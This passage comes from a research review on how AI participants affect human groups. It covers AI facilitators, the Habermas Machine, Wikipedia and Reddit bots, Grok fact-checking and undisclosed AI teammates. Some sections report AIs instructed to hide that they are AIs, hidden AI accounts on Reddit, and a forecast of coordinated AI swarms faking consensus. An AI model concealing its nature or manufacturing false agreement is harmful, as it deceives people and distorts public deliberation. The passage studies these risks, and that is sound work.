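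Chen and colleagues also showed participants nine of their own encounters and asked whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Participants were about 0.46 points less willing, on a five-point scale, when they believed the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents, this difference disappeared and even reversed. People were also more willing to adopt descriptions that resembled their own or were close to the group's average.

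The paper concludes that people resist AI-written descriptions until pressure to conform overcomes the resistance, and that hiding which members are AIs removes a protection against their influence. The evidence is suggestive at best. People guessed who was an AI from the text, so they may have disliked stiff geometric sentences and then attributed them to an AI. The analysis also treats 495 ratings as independent, although they came from 55 people, and the reversal rests on six of them. To test the effect of perceived identity, researchers would have to randomly label the same sentences "human" or "AI".

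The lower satisfaction is easier to interpret. People had a financial reason to write what most partners wrote, even if they didn't think it was a good description. A workplace team might likewise fill in its weekly updates under headings that an AI introduced and most members find useless.

### From descriptions to social norms

A shared description of a tangram is a convention, which is very different from a social norm about how people treat each other. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains the difference by people's interests. People mainly want to do what others do when a convention is in place, so they give up little by following it. Following a social norm often requires a sacrifice, such as sharing fairly or returning a favour. People follow the norm if they expect enough others to do so, and those who break it may face gossip or exclusion.

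Much of what an AI participant could influence in a chat is closer to convention, such as greetings, project names and the format of updates. The tangram game is a reasonable model for these conventions, and even a single AI voice changed the words small teams used in the puzzle experiment by Riedl and colleagues. Norms about who does unpopular work or whether juniors may contradict seniors are different, because people have something to lose by breaking them and know which colleagues would hold it against them. In the tangram game, eighteen agents can make "triangle" the safest word without making anyone feel guilty for saying "rabbit". An AI that can delete messages or remove members could support a norm more directly, as bots that enforce existing rules already do.

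The participants, agents and task also limit how far the results extend. The participants were students at Chinese universities writing in English, which was probably not the first language of most of them. People may borrow an AI's phrasing more readily when they trust its command of the language more than their own. All the agents came from one model family, and every group described the same figure.

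The percentages also don't transfer to ordinary group chats. In the game, only one person read each message, whereas in a chat everyone does. An AI that makes up a fifth of a team could therefore reach every member with each summary it posts, but the members could also see each other ignoring it. The 25 per cent threshold from Centola and colleagues is no better as a guide, because their minority arrived after the group had settled on a name and never adopted it, while Chen's agents were there from the start and adjusted to their partners.

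Random pairing also differs from real organisations, where people mostly talk within their own teams. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, people with fixed neighbours kept several local names in use. If a company puts the same assistant in every team's chat, people who never meet would be reading messages from the same assistant. The teams' ways of speaking could then become more alike, even if each team had only one AI among five members.

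## Do groups decide better with an AI facilitator?

An AI facilitator can help a group find the right answer, but it can also get people to share more facts, or leave them more satisfied, without improving their decision. Experiments on facilitation measure up to four outcomes: how much of their knowledge members share, whether they choose the best option, how much they agree, and how they feel about the discussion. A good result on one outcome is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

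### Hidden profiles

To judge the quality of a decision, researchers need a task with a right answer. Many use a hidden profile, in which group members can find the best option only if they share facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to hire either Maria or Tom, and every strength counts equally.

| | Ana knows | Ben knows | Carla knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
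| Maria's strengths | Speaks Spanish | Has led a team | Knows the software | 3 |
| Tom's strengths | Good references, long experience | Good references, long experience | Good references, long experience | 2 |

Before the discussion, each group member knows two of Tom's strengths and only one of Maria's, so each prefers Tom. If they begin by saying whom they prefer, they will find that they agree and may stop there. If they discuss the facts first, any of them could bring up Tom's references, but only Carla can bring up Maria's software skills. If she does, nobody else can confirm it, and people tend to give less weight to facts that only one person knows.

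Sharing some of the facts may not be enough. If Ana mentions that Maria speaks Spanish, Ben and Carla each see a tie, and Ana still prefers Tom. If Ben then mentions that Maria has led a team, Carla can tell that Maria is the better candidate, but Ana and Ben see a tie until Carla shares what she knows too.

A facilitator could help without knowing anything about Maria or Tom. It could ask Carla what she knows, which might bring out the missing fact. It might also help the group make better use of facts already mentioned by listing each candidate's strengths, or by arguing for Maria if everyone settles on Tom too quickly.

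### More facts but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6 overall and Myloria 2, but each member had only some of the facts, and those put Myloria ahead.

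About 70 groups had no help. Similar numbers had a single message encouraging everyone to share, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators did not know any of the facts. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons.

| | No help | One-off message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
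|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen Eldoron by counting the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. But these groups did not choose Eldoron more often. Compared with no help, the results are compatible with a change in how often groups chose it of between a 23 percentage point fall and a 6 point rise.

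The table's last row suggests why. With the AI facilitator, 63 per cent of groups had mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron by a simple count, yet only 23 per cent chose it. Groups' choices depended more on what they had said about Myloria than about Eldoron. People who initially prefer Myloria may keep thinking mainly about it, however many facts about the other cities come up. The count is only the researchers' standard, though, and a group that cared more about humidity than about friendly residents wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

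### A facilitator that improved decisions

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much better result. 138 groups of three each chose among three candidates for a professorship. A third of the groups had no AI, a third had a facilitator that posted to everyone, and in the remaining third each member had a facilitator that messaged them privately. The AI, GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had contributed little, or play devil's advocate. It had no access to the candidates' ratings.

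All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33 per cent), and in 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with each of the two kinds of facilitator. For both kinds combined, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 7 to 41 points. This interval does not overlap with the one from the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

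Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator worked because it targeted several problems at once and stepped in only when a second prompt to GPT-5 had judged that this would help. That is plausible, but their task was also easier in three ways:

- The members' facts pointed to three different candidates, one of whom was the right one. So no group started with a shared wrong favourite, and one member always had reason to argue for the right person.
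- Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The AI's summaries followed a template that counted these ratings for each candidate, so a group that had shared enough could read the answer off the summary.
- The shared facilitator's instructions listed which member had private information on which topics, such as teaching or funding. Facilitators of real committees rarely know this.

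The measure of success also mixes accuracy with agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with AI were more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading the last member. The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone had not cast a final vote, which could distort the comparison if exclusions were more common in one condition.

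The shared and private facilitators did equally well, but with only 46 groups each, the true difference could be as large as 20 points either way. They may have helped in different ways. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the right candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a significant gain, but they repeated facts that everybody already knew roughly half as often. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some with private facilitators disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". Since accuracy did not clearly differ, the shared facilitator looks like the better default because everyone can check what it says.

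### An AI that knows some or all of the facts

The AI can also have facts of its own. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 teams of students in Germany choose one of four candidates for a pilot job. The students talked face to face, and some teams could use a laptop to consult "Alex", an AI teammate based on GPT-3.5.

| | Right candidate | Facts known to only one member that the team mentioned |
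|---|---|---|
| Three students, no AI | 28% | 39% |
| Three students and an AI that knew all the facts | 68% | 79% |
| Two students and an AI that knew only the third member's facts | 29% | 58% |

Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The 68 per cent result shows that teams often accept the right answer from an AI that has it, which is different from facilitation. A workplace assistant that can read everyone's files might sometimes have the right answer too.

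When Alex had only the facts given to a third member, it recommended a wrong candidate. Teams followed its recommendation 41 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when it had all the facts. They were right to doubt the recommendation, but they also failed to benefit from Alex's facts, which were true. Zercher and colleagues think this was because no human could confirm those facts, the same problem that Carla has with Maria's software skills.

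Of the 15 teams that found the right candidate without an AI that knew everything, 14 had at least one student who preferred that candidate before the discussion. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two facilitation experiments, because one member's facts always favoured the right answer in the professorship task, while nobody's did in the city task. AI facilitators may be good at helping someone who is right to convince the others, but poor at helping a group discover an answer that none of its members started with. Researchers could test this by giving the professorship facilitator a task in which everyone starts with the same wrong favourite.

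### When people like a facilitator that changes little

Many group decisions, such as how to divide a budget, have no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each round, members first divided a budget among three of the charities on their own, then talked for five minutes and divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

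In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each had one round without AI, one with an AI that mostly summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement and responded with questions. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members divided the money identically. Neither AI increased agreement significantly, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91.

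The AIs did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the questioning AI than in rounds without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Transcripts suggest that the AIs repeated individual members' unusual proposals, which everyone else then used as starting points. The analysis was exploratory, and each charity came up only once per group, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results support the concern that a facilitator's summaries can favour one side.

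Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the survey measures nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be slightly harsh, because someone who sees the AI repeat their only message to the group has some reason to feel included, even if they spoke no more than before.

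| | Information shared | Right decision | Agreement | Members' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues, AI facilitator | More | No gain | High in all conditions | Same ratings of the group and task |
| Córdova and colleagues, shared facilitator | More | 33% to 57% | More unanimous votes | Same ratings of the discussion |
| Zercher and colleagues, AI with all the facts | More | 28% to 68% | Not measured | More trust in the AI than when it had some of the facts |
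| Parisi and colleagues, summarising or questioning AI | Not measured | No right answer | No significant gain | Preferred to no facilitator |

Participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a facilitator helps. Those who made better decisions with AI did not rate their discussions more highly, and those who preferred having a facilitator did not clearly benefit from it.

### Who talks when an AI facilitates

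The table shows how much humans and AIs wrote, on average, during a five-minute discussion in the charity experiments. The last three rows come from the smaller study, which had different participants and gave each model only basic instructions to help the group agree.

| Facilitator | Messages by the three humans | Words by the humans | Messages by the AI | Words by the AI | Variance of the humans' turns |
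|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 134 | – | – | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarising | 14.0 | 128 | 4.3 | 186 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioning | 14.0 | 132 | 3.9 | 120 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, basic | 12.4 | 122 | 2.0 | 226 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic | 10.3 | 116 | 6.1 | 539 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, basic | 10.9 | 100 | 5.1 | 579 | 2.1 |

With basic instructions, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80 per cent of all the words, but participants preferred them to Claude Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. With more specific instructions, Gemini wrote at least 65 per cent less, and the humans wrote nearly as much as they did without AI.

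No facilitator clearly made participation more equal. Participation varied least with Gemini's basic instructions, but the humans also posted the fewest messages in that condition, which tends to reduce the variance. In the professorship experiment, the AI changed neither the number of messages nor the Gini coefficient of words, which was already low at about 0.19.

In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, the AI drew facts from people who would otherwise have contributed none, even though the total number of messages members sent stayed about the same. It did this partly by calling on people. On average, 68 per cent of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. Some participants said this encouraged them to share, but another felt "singled out". The AI's messages were also long, averaging 79 words compared with nine for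 the human facilitators, and participants found the AI somewhat more distracting.

AI facilitators can probably say less without making groups perform worse. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own facilitation rules by studying recorded group conversations and participants' feedback, then tested the rules with 154 new groups of three. The AI posted 25 per cent fewer messages than AIs with instructions written by experts, and its groups did about as well on their tasks and reported less friction. But the expert instructions had been used with different groups in an earlier study, and because every group had an AI facilitator, the comparison can't show whether either AI was better than none.

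### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also help people find common ground without joining their conversation. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements for a group to endorse. Its users do not talk to each other at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

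1. Around five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system keeps the winner of this simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it runs four such elections with 16 drafts each.
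3. The members rank the four winning statements, and the same voting rule selects one.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques. The members rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose that in a group of five, two members prefer lowering the voting age, then a trial in local elections, then no change. Two others have the opposite order, and the fifth likes the trial best. The trial wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though only one person ranks it first. The method also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

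More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison did not include professional mediators. Members also preferred the statement revised in response to the critiques to the original one about two thirds of the time.

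Members' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person had switched to the majority's side in one of every five groups of five. It did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But nobody in either condition talked to each other, so the experiment does not show that the machine works better than a conversation.

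The machine's statements can represent minority opinions fairly. Members on the minority side made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions within the groups still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### Objections and successors

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation organised around consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's objection that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in views about what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation, but a procedure in which participants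 never talk to each other leaves little room for those relationships.

In response to the worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can also describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. A statement could also win broad support by being vague, but outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, which is somewhat reassuring. A more serious limitation is that the machine does not check facts, so if all five members share a misconception, they may endorse a statement that repeats it. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiments cannot show whether the machine improves decisions.

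In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. They suggest that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. This would make the system more flexible, but someone would have to decide how much weight a minority deserves, which supports Palomo Hernández's point.

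The machine could in principle combine hundreds of opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention would then be the main limit, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would no longer have to consider each other's arguments themselves.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tests whether AI can prepare people to talk to each other. In 391 groups of three, members discussed a US policy after spending seven minutes chatting privately with an AI, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. The AI asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Discussions were of higher quality after the AI chats than after the video (d = 0.31) or the written questions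 (d = 0.27), especially in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model that had chatted with participants scored the discussions on criteria such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, so it may have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. However, the researchers compared its scores with those of another model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

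## What have bots done in online communities?

Bots in online communities have removed vandalism, posted rules, rebuked people for racist abuse and kept regular members company. Researchers followed some of these communities for weeks or years, so they could observe who stopped coming back, which a short laboratory chat cannot show. Most of these bots followed scripts. Since 2025, people have also encountered accounts run by language models in public threads, but there is much less evidence on their effects.

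### Wikipedia's vandal fighters

Anyone can edit Wikipedia or undo ("revert") someone else's edit. In 2006, after vandals had added the cartoon character Squidward to articles across the site, an administrator built a bot that searched for such text and removed it. Its best-known successor, ClueBot NG, used machine learning to recognise vandalism, but its response was scripted. It always reverted the edit and left a standard warning. By 2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds.

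ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Without the bot, reverts took almost twice as long. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they eventually found the remaining vandalism. The bot therefore mainly sped up reverts, so readers saw vandalism for less time.

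Fast rejection may also have driven away people who meant well. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers judged from each newcomer's first edits whether they were trying to help, without seeing the edits' dates. From 2006 onwards, the share they judged well-meaning stayed at roughly 80 per cent. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

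Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those who were reverted had about 39 per cent lower odds of staying. If the revert came from a bot or software that helps people revert quickly, the odds were a further 88 per cent lower. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 99 per cent.

Bots were probably not the main cause of the decline in newcomer retention on Wikipedia. People made most of the automated rejections, using programs such as Huggle, which showed them a queue of suspicious edits that they could reject with a single click. The timing doesn't fit well either. Most of the fall in retention had happened by early 2007, but the tools' share of reverts of well-meaning newcomers grew from zero in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2010. Wikipedia was also raising its standards in those years. The tools more likely made an existing problem worse.

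Automated reverting may have driven newcomers away partly by leaving them with no one to talk to. Wikipedia's etiquette is to discuss a revert on the article's talk page. When newcomers tried this in 2010, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56 per cent of the time. Huggle users replied 7 per cent of the time on average, and the major bots never replied because nobody had programmed them to. After automated reverts, 918 newcomers made 2,250 attempts to start a discussion. A language model could now answer every such attempt, but nobody has tested whether an explanation from an AI would persuade newcomers to stay.

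### Rules at the top of the thread

Scripted messages can also bring newcomers in. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over 29 days, and software posted a notice at the top of some of them. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and it gave the number of moderators. The moderators adjusted their own pages so they could not see which discussions had the notice.

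The notice increased comments from newcomers by 70 per cent on average, and raised the chance that volunteer moderators would let such a comment stand from 52.5 per cent to about 61 per cent. In a discussion that would have attracted 100 comments from newcomers without the notice, moderators would have kept about 53 and removed 47. With the notice, newcomers would post 170 comments, and moderators would keep about 104 and remove 66.

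The experiment is strong evidence that the notice worked on r/science, because it was large and the moderators did not know which discussions had the notice. The software could only record people who commented, so it is unclear whether the notice made the same people behave better or attracted people who would have followed the rules anyway.

Other reminders have had less effect. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven types of message, such as appeals to social norms, empathy or reputation, as they entered a simulated social media feed. None of the types significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The notice on r/science may have worked better because it stated specific rules where people were about to comment, and because the forum had moderators to enforce them.

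### Rebukes from strangers

Unlike a notice, a rebuke singles out one person. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Kevin Munger delivered rebukes through "bots", which were accounts he controlled and presented as ordinary men. In August and September 2015, he found 242 white men on Twitter who had tweeted an anti-black slur at another user. He left some of them alone and reminded the others, in the same short message, that such language hurts real people.

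The accounts had cartoon profile pictures that differed only in skin colour, and names to match. Some had at most ten followers, while others had about 500, which Munger had bought. Only the white accounts with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Men who heard from one of these accounts used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week than expected from the control group, and 0.11 fewer times a day over a month. After two months there was no detectable effect.

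The accounts all sent the same words, so any difference in their effects came from who seemed to be speaking. This fits normative influence, since the men responded to someone who looked like a respected member of their own group. But each version reached only about 50 men, and a significant effect in one version does not mean that the others had none. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those who received the message from a black account with few followers used the slur more often.

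*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested replies to hate speech with 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter). Some users who had posted hate speech received a generic message, while others received one that a language model had written for their particular post. The messages either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of misbehaving online. The generic warning significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored messages did not and may even have made it worse. One possible reason is that a reply about the content of a post invites more argument than a standard warning does.

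### A bot that the regulars raised

The bots described so far corrected people or told them what to do. In *Beyond Dyadic Interactions*, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2019) argued that designers should also consider chatbots as members of a community, because nearly all existing chatbots were built to talk with one person. They then tried this on Twitch, where people broadcast themselves playing games while viewers chat. *It Takes a Village* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that spent three weeks in a channel with a small group of regulars.

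"BabyBot" was scripted to grow from a baby that made gurgling noises into a child and then a teenager. It learned to talk from the chat using a Markov chain, a simple method that picks each word according to which words have followed the previous ones. It therefore used the community's vocabulary without understanding what it wrote. A researcher watched it at all times in case it became offensive.

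According to Luria, Seering and colleagues (2020), the bot was meant to start conversations, support moderation and encourage people to reflect on their community. It was most successful at starting conversations. When it asked what regulars were like, they replied with compliments and jokes about each other. Its hunger led to a running joke about one user who kept feeding it vodka, whom the others blamed for "ruining" it. Some users tried to teach it better manners. Choosing a name for it led to a discussion about gender.

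The regulars' treatment of the bot changed over the three weeks. At first they tested its commands and sometimes insulted or threatened it, mostly in fun, when it did not respond as they wanted. This faded as they got used to the bot. They voted to rename it PeteBot, and one of them bought it a five-dollar subscription to the channel so it could use the community's emoticons. They also began to greet it when they arrived, as they did each other. They had only ever treated the channel's older bot, which posted announcements, as a tool.

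BabyBot posted 1,154 messages, about a sixth of the total and over nine times as many as the average human. In the mountain-rescue experiment, an AI that posted more than anyone else seems to have left students feeling less valued. The regulars on Twitch didn't seem to mind how much BabyBot posted, perhaps because it knew nothing. Like the robot in the railway game, it gave people something to react to. It asked questions they could answer and said odd things they enjoyed interpreting. Seering and colleagues found that BabyBot was less engaging when it sounded like an ordinary user.

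The study covered one friendly channel, whose host helped make the bot entertaining. Only 18 of the 46 people who posted in the chat interacted with the bot directly. The study had no similar channel without a bot, so it cannot show whether the bot made people talk to each other more. Much of the appeal may also have been novelty, since three weeks is a short time.

### Calling on Grok

People on X can ask Grok a question, often "is this true?", in the middle of an argument with a stranger. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 requests to Grok from the feature's first three months, March to May 2025. Almost 80 per cent were replies in existing threads. Requests for information were the most common (36.6 per cent), followed by requests to check a claim (17.8 per cent). Another 12.5 per cent fell under "debate", which included asking Grok who was right.

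Most users tried Grok only once. Repeat users used it for debate more often than one-time users did (18.6 against 10.3 per cent), so some of them may have wanted support in an argument more than information.

People have continued to ask Grok to check posts on a large scale. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found 47,899 such requests in a 10 per cent sample from January and February 2026, which implies almost half a million in two months. Some were not sincere. A language model classified about a quarter as rhetorical or containing no question, and spot checks found people tagging Grok to mock the post's author.

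When Grok gave a clear verdict on posts that people had publicly doubted, it called 51.4 per cent of them true. In Community Notes, X's other system for checking posts, volunteers write short notes about posts and rate each other's notes, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes supporting posts that people had asked Grok about, and X could not show any of them beneath the posts.

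Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers in this sample named a source or gave a link. Wack and Warren also cite a study by Thomas Renault and colleagues, in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). Many of the posts must therefore have been hard to judge.

There is less evidence about what Grok does to the people in the thread:

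| Possible effect | What researchers measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human posting | The typical answer got 44 views and no replies | Whether people post more or less because Grok is there |
| Volunteer fact-checking | Posts with more requests to Grok did not get significantly more displayed notes | What volunteers would do without Grok |
| Civility | Fewer personal attacks on people who used Grok to correct others | Whether Grok was the reason |
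| Trust | How often Grok's verdicts match those of others | Whether readers believe Grok, or trust each other less |

The figures on posting and volunteers come from Bobek and colleagues, who suggest that most of Grok's answers are more like private consultations than public rulings, even though everyone can read them. Grok usually answered within three minutes, while the first displayed note, if there was one, typically took 21 hours, so Grok could have made volunteers feel that a note was unnecessary. The study found no sign of this, but every post in it had at least one request to Grok, so there were no posts without requests to compare them with.

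Caramancion's *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 100 replies that corrected false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who had made the correction in their own words received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who had used Grok. Caramancion suggests that a correction from an AI feels less like a personal challenge.

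The selection of replies may explain much of this difference. The sample included only corrections that had received at least one reply. For someone who wrote their own correction, that reply would normally come from another person. For someone who tagged Grok, Grok's own answer might have been enough, so some of these corrections may have had no human response. Asking Grok whether a claim was true also counted as a correction, and a question gives people less to attack than a contradiction does. A fairer test would compare only corrections that other people had answered, or randomly assign people to write a correction themselves or ask Grok.

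### Floods of AI replies

Grok normally replies only when someone tags it. Other accounts post AI-written replies without being asked, and one owner may run hundreds of them. Nobody outside the platforms can count these accounts reliably, because a well-written AI reply looks much like a human one. This also makes it hard to measure how they affect human posting or trust.

In a 2025 experiment, Anders Giovanni Møller and colleagues had 680 Americans hold small online discussions, some with AI tools such as suggested replies. Some tools led people to write more, but participants perceived the discussions as lower in quality and less authentic. People still decided what to post, so fully automated replies could have quite different effects.

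Some communities have restricted AI-written text without waiting for better evidence. The English Wikipedia had relied on ClueBot NG for years to remove bad text, but in March 2026 it prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copyediting one's own text and for translation.

### Can coordinated accounts fake a consensus?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argue that many AI accounts working together are the greater danger. People often judge what others believe by what they see others post. Older bot networks could exploit this only crudely, because they repeated the same messages and were fairly easy to detect. In a "swarm", each account could have its own personality and memory, adopt a community's way of talking, and adjust its messages to people's reactions.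 One operator could then make a single opinion look as if many people had reached it independently. Members who disagree might change their minds, or stop saying what they think because they believe they are alone.

Parts of this argument already have some support:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI accounts can pass as members of a community | Researchers ran hidden AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview for months |
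| Fake popularity can add to an account's influence | Munger's bought followers seem to have done so, for one group of accounts |
| Several AI voices can persuade more than one | Three agents had more influence than one with the same arguments, on one of two topics |
| Operators use AI to imitate public discussion | OpenAI reported in 2025 that a covert network had used ChatGPT to write posts as well as replies to them |
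| A swarm can change what a whole community believes | Forecast |

The tangram experiments also show that agents who write alike can draw people towards their wording, at least when people are rewarded for agreeing. But these results are far from showing that agents can change a community's mind. People in the laboratory could not scroll past what the agents wrote, as members of an online community can. OpenAI found little sign that the covert campaigns it uncovered had reached many real people. Regulars who have known each other for years, like those on Twitch, may also give little weight to a dozen new accounts that suddenly agree.

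Investigators are likely to find the clumsier campaigns, so those campaigns' failures are weak evidence of what a skilled operator could do. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead of trying to recognise AI text, and offering people ways to prove they are human while staying anonymous. Looking for coordination depends on the platforms, because only they have the records that might show that one operator controls twenty accounts agreeing in a thread.

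## Does it matter whether people know that a participant is an AI?

People in a short text chat usually cannot tell which members are AIs, and an AI can affect the conversation whether or not they know it is an AI. Knowing matters mainly because it lets people decide what to reveal and which personal stories to believe, and because it can lead them to treat the AI, or the person it represents, less generously.

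### Whether people can tell

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put undisclosed AIs into small groups. In August and September 2025, 905 people joined 572 groups of three for ten-minute text chats. They ranked items for survival in the cold, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some groups had three humans, and the others had one or two AIs. Every member had the display name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AIs wrote casually, made occasional small errors and were instructed never to reveal that they were AIs. Participants were not told that AIs might be present until a questionnaire at the end asked them about each teammate.

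They answered "AI" for 31 per cent of the AIs and 28 per cent of the humans, so they could barely tell the two apart. They were unsure in about one case in six.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, analysed the answers of 786 of these participants with a standard measure of detection:

d′ = z(share of AIs called "AI") − z(share of humans called "AI"),

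where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If people called 84 per cent of the AIs and 50 per cent of the humans "AI", d′ would be about 1. Here it was 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.26. People may therefore have had a slight ability to detect the AIs, but not a useful one. Those who knew more about AI did no better.

A statistical model that used features of the messages did much better than the participants. In triads with two humans and one AI, it picked out the AI 95 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The AIs used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone. However, the model was trained on labelled examples of these particular AIs, so it might do worse with others. Participants relied on other, misleading signs. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, although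 the AIs were no faster than the humans, and they took a chatty style as a sign of a human, although the AIs' style was chattier.

People may spot AIs better if they know to look for them. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined three-minute chats in groups of four and had to say which of the others were human. They recognised 66 per cent of the humans, but half of the participants they took for humans were AIs. The AIs in this study were also easier to spot, because most ran on small models and their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' and contained fewer spelling mistakes.

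### What the undisclosed AIs did to their groups

Each AI in the Social Blindspot experiment had one of two personas. Supportive AIs encouraged others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and disagreed. Two people who did not know which groups contained AIs rated the quality of the discussions. The table shows differences from all-human triads, measured in standard deviations.

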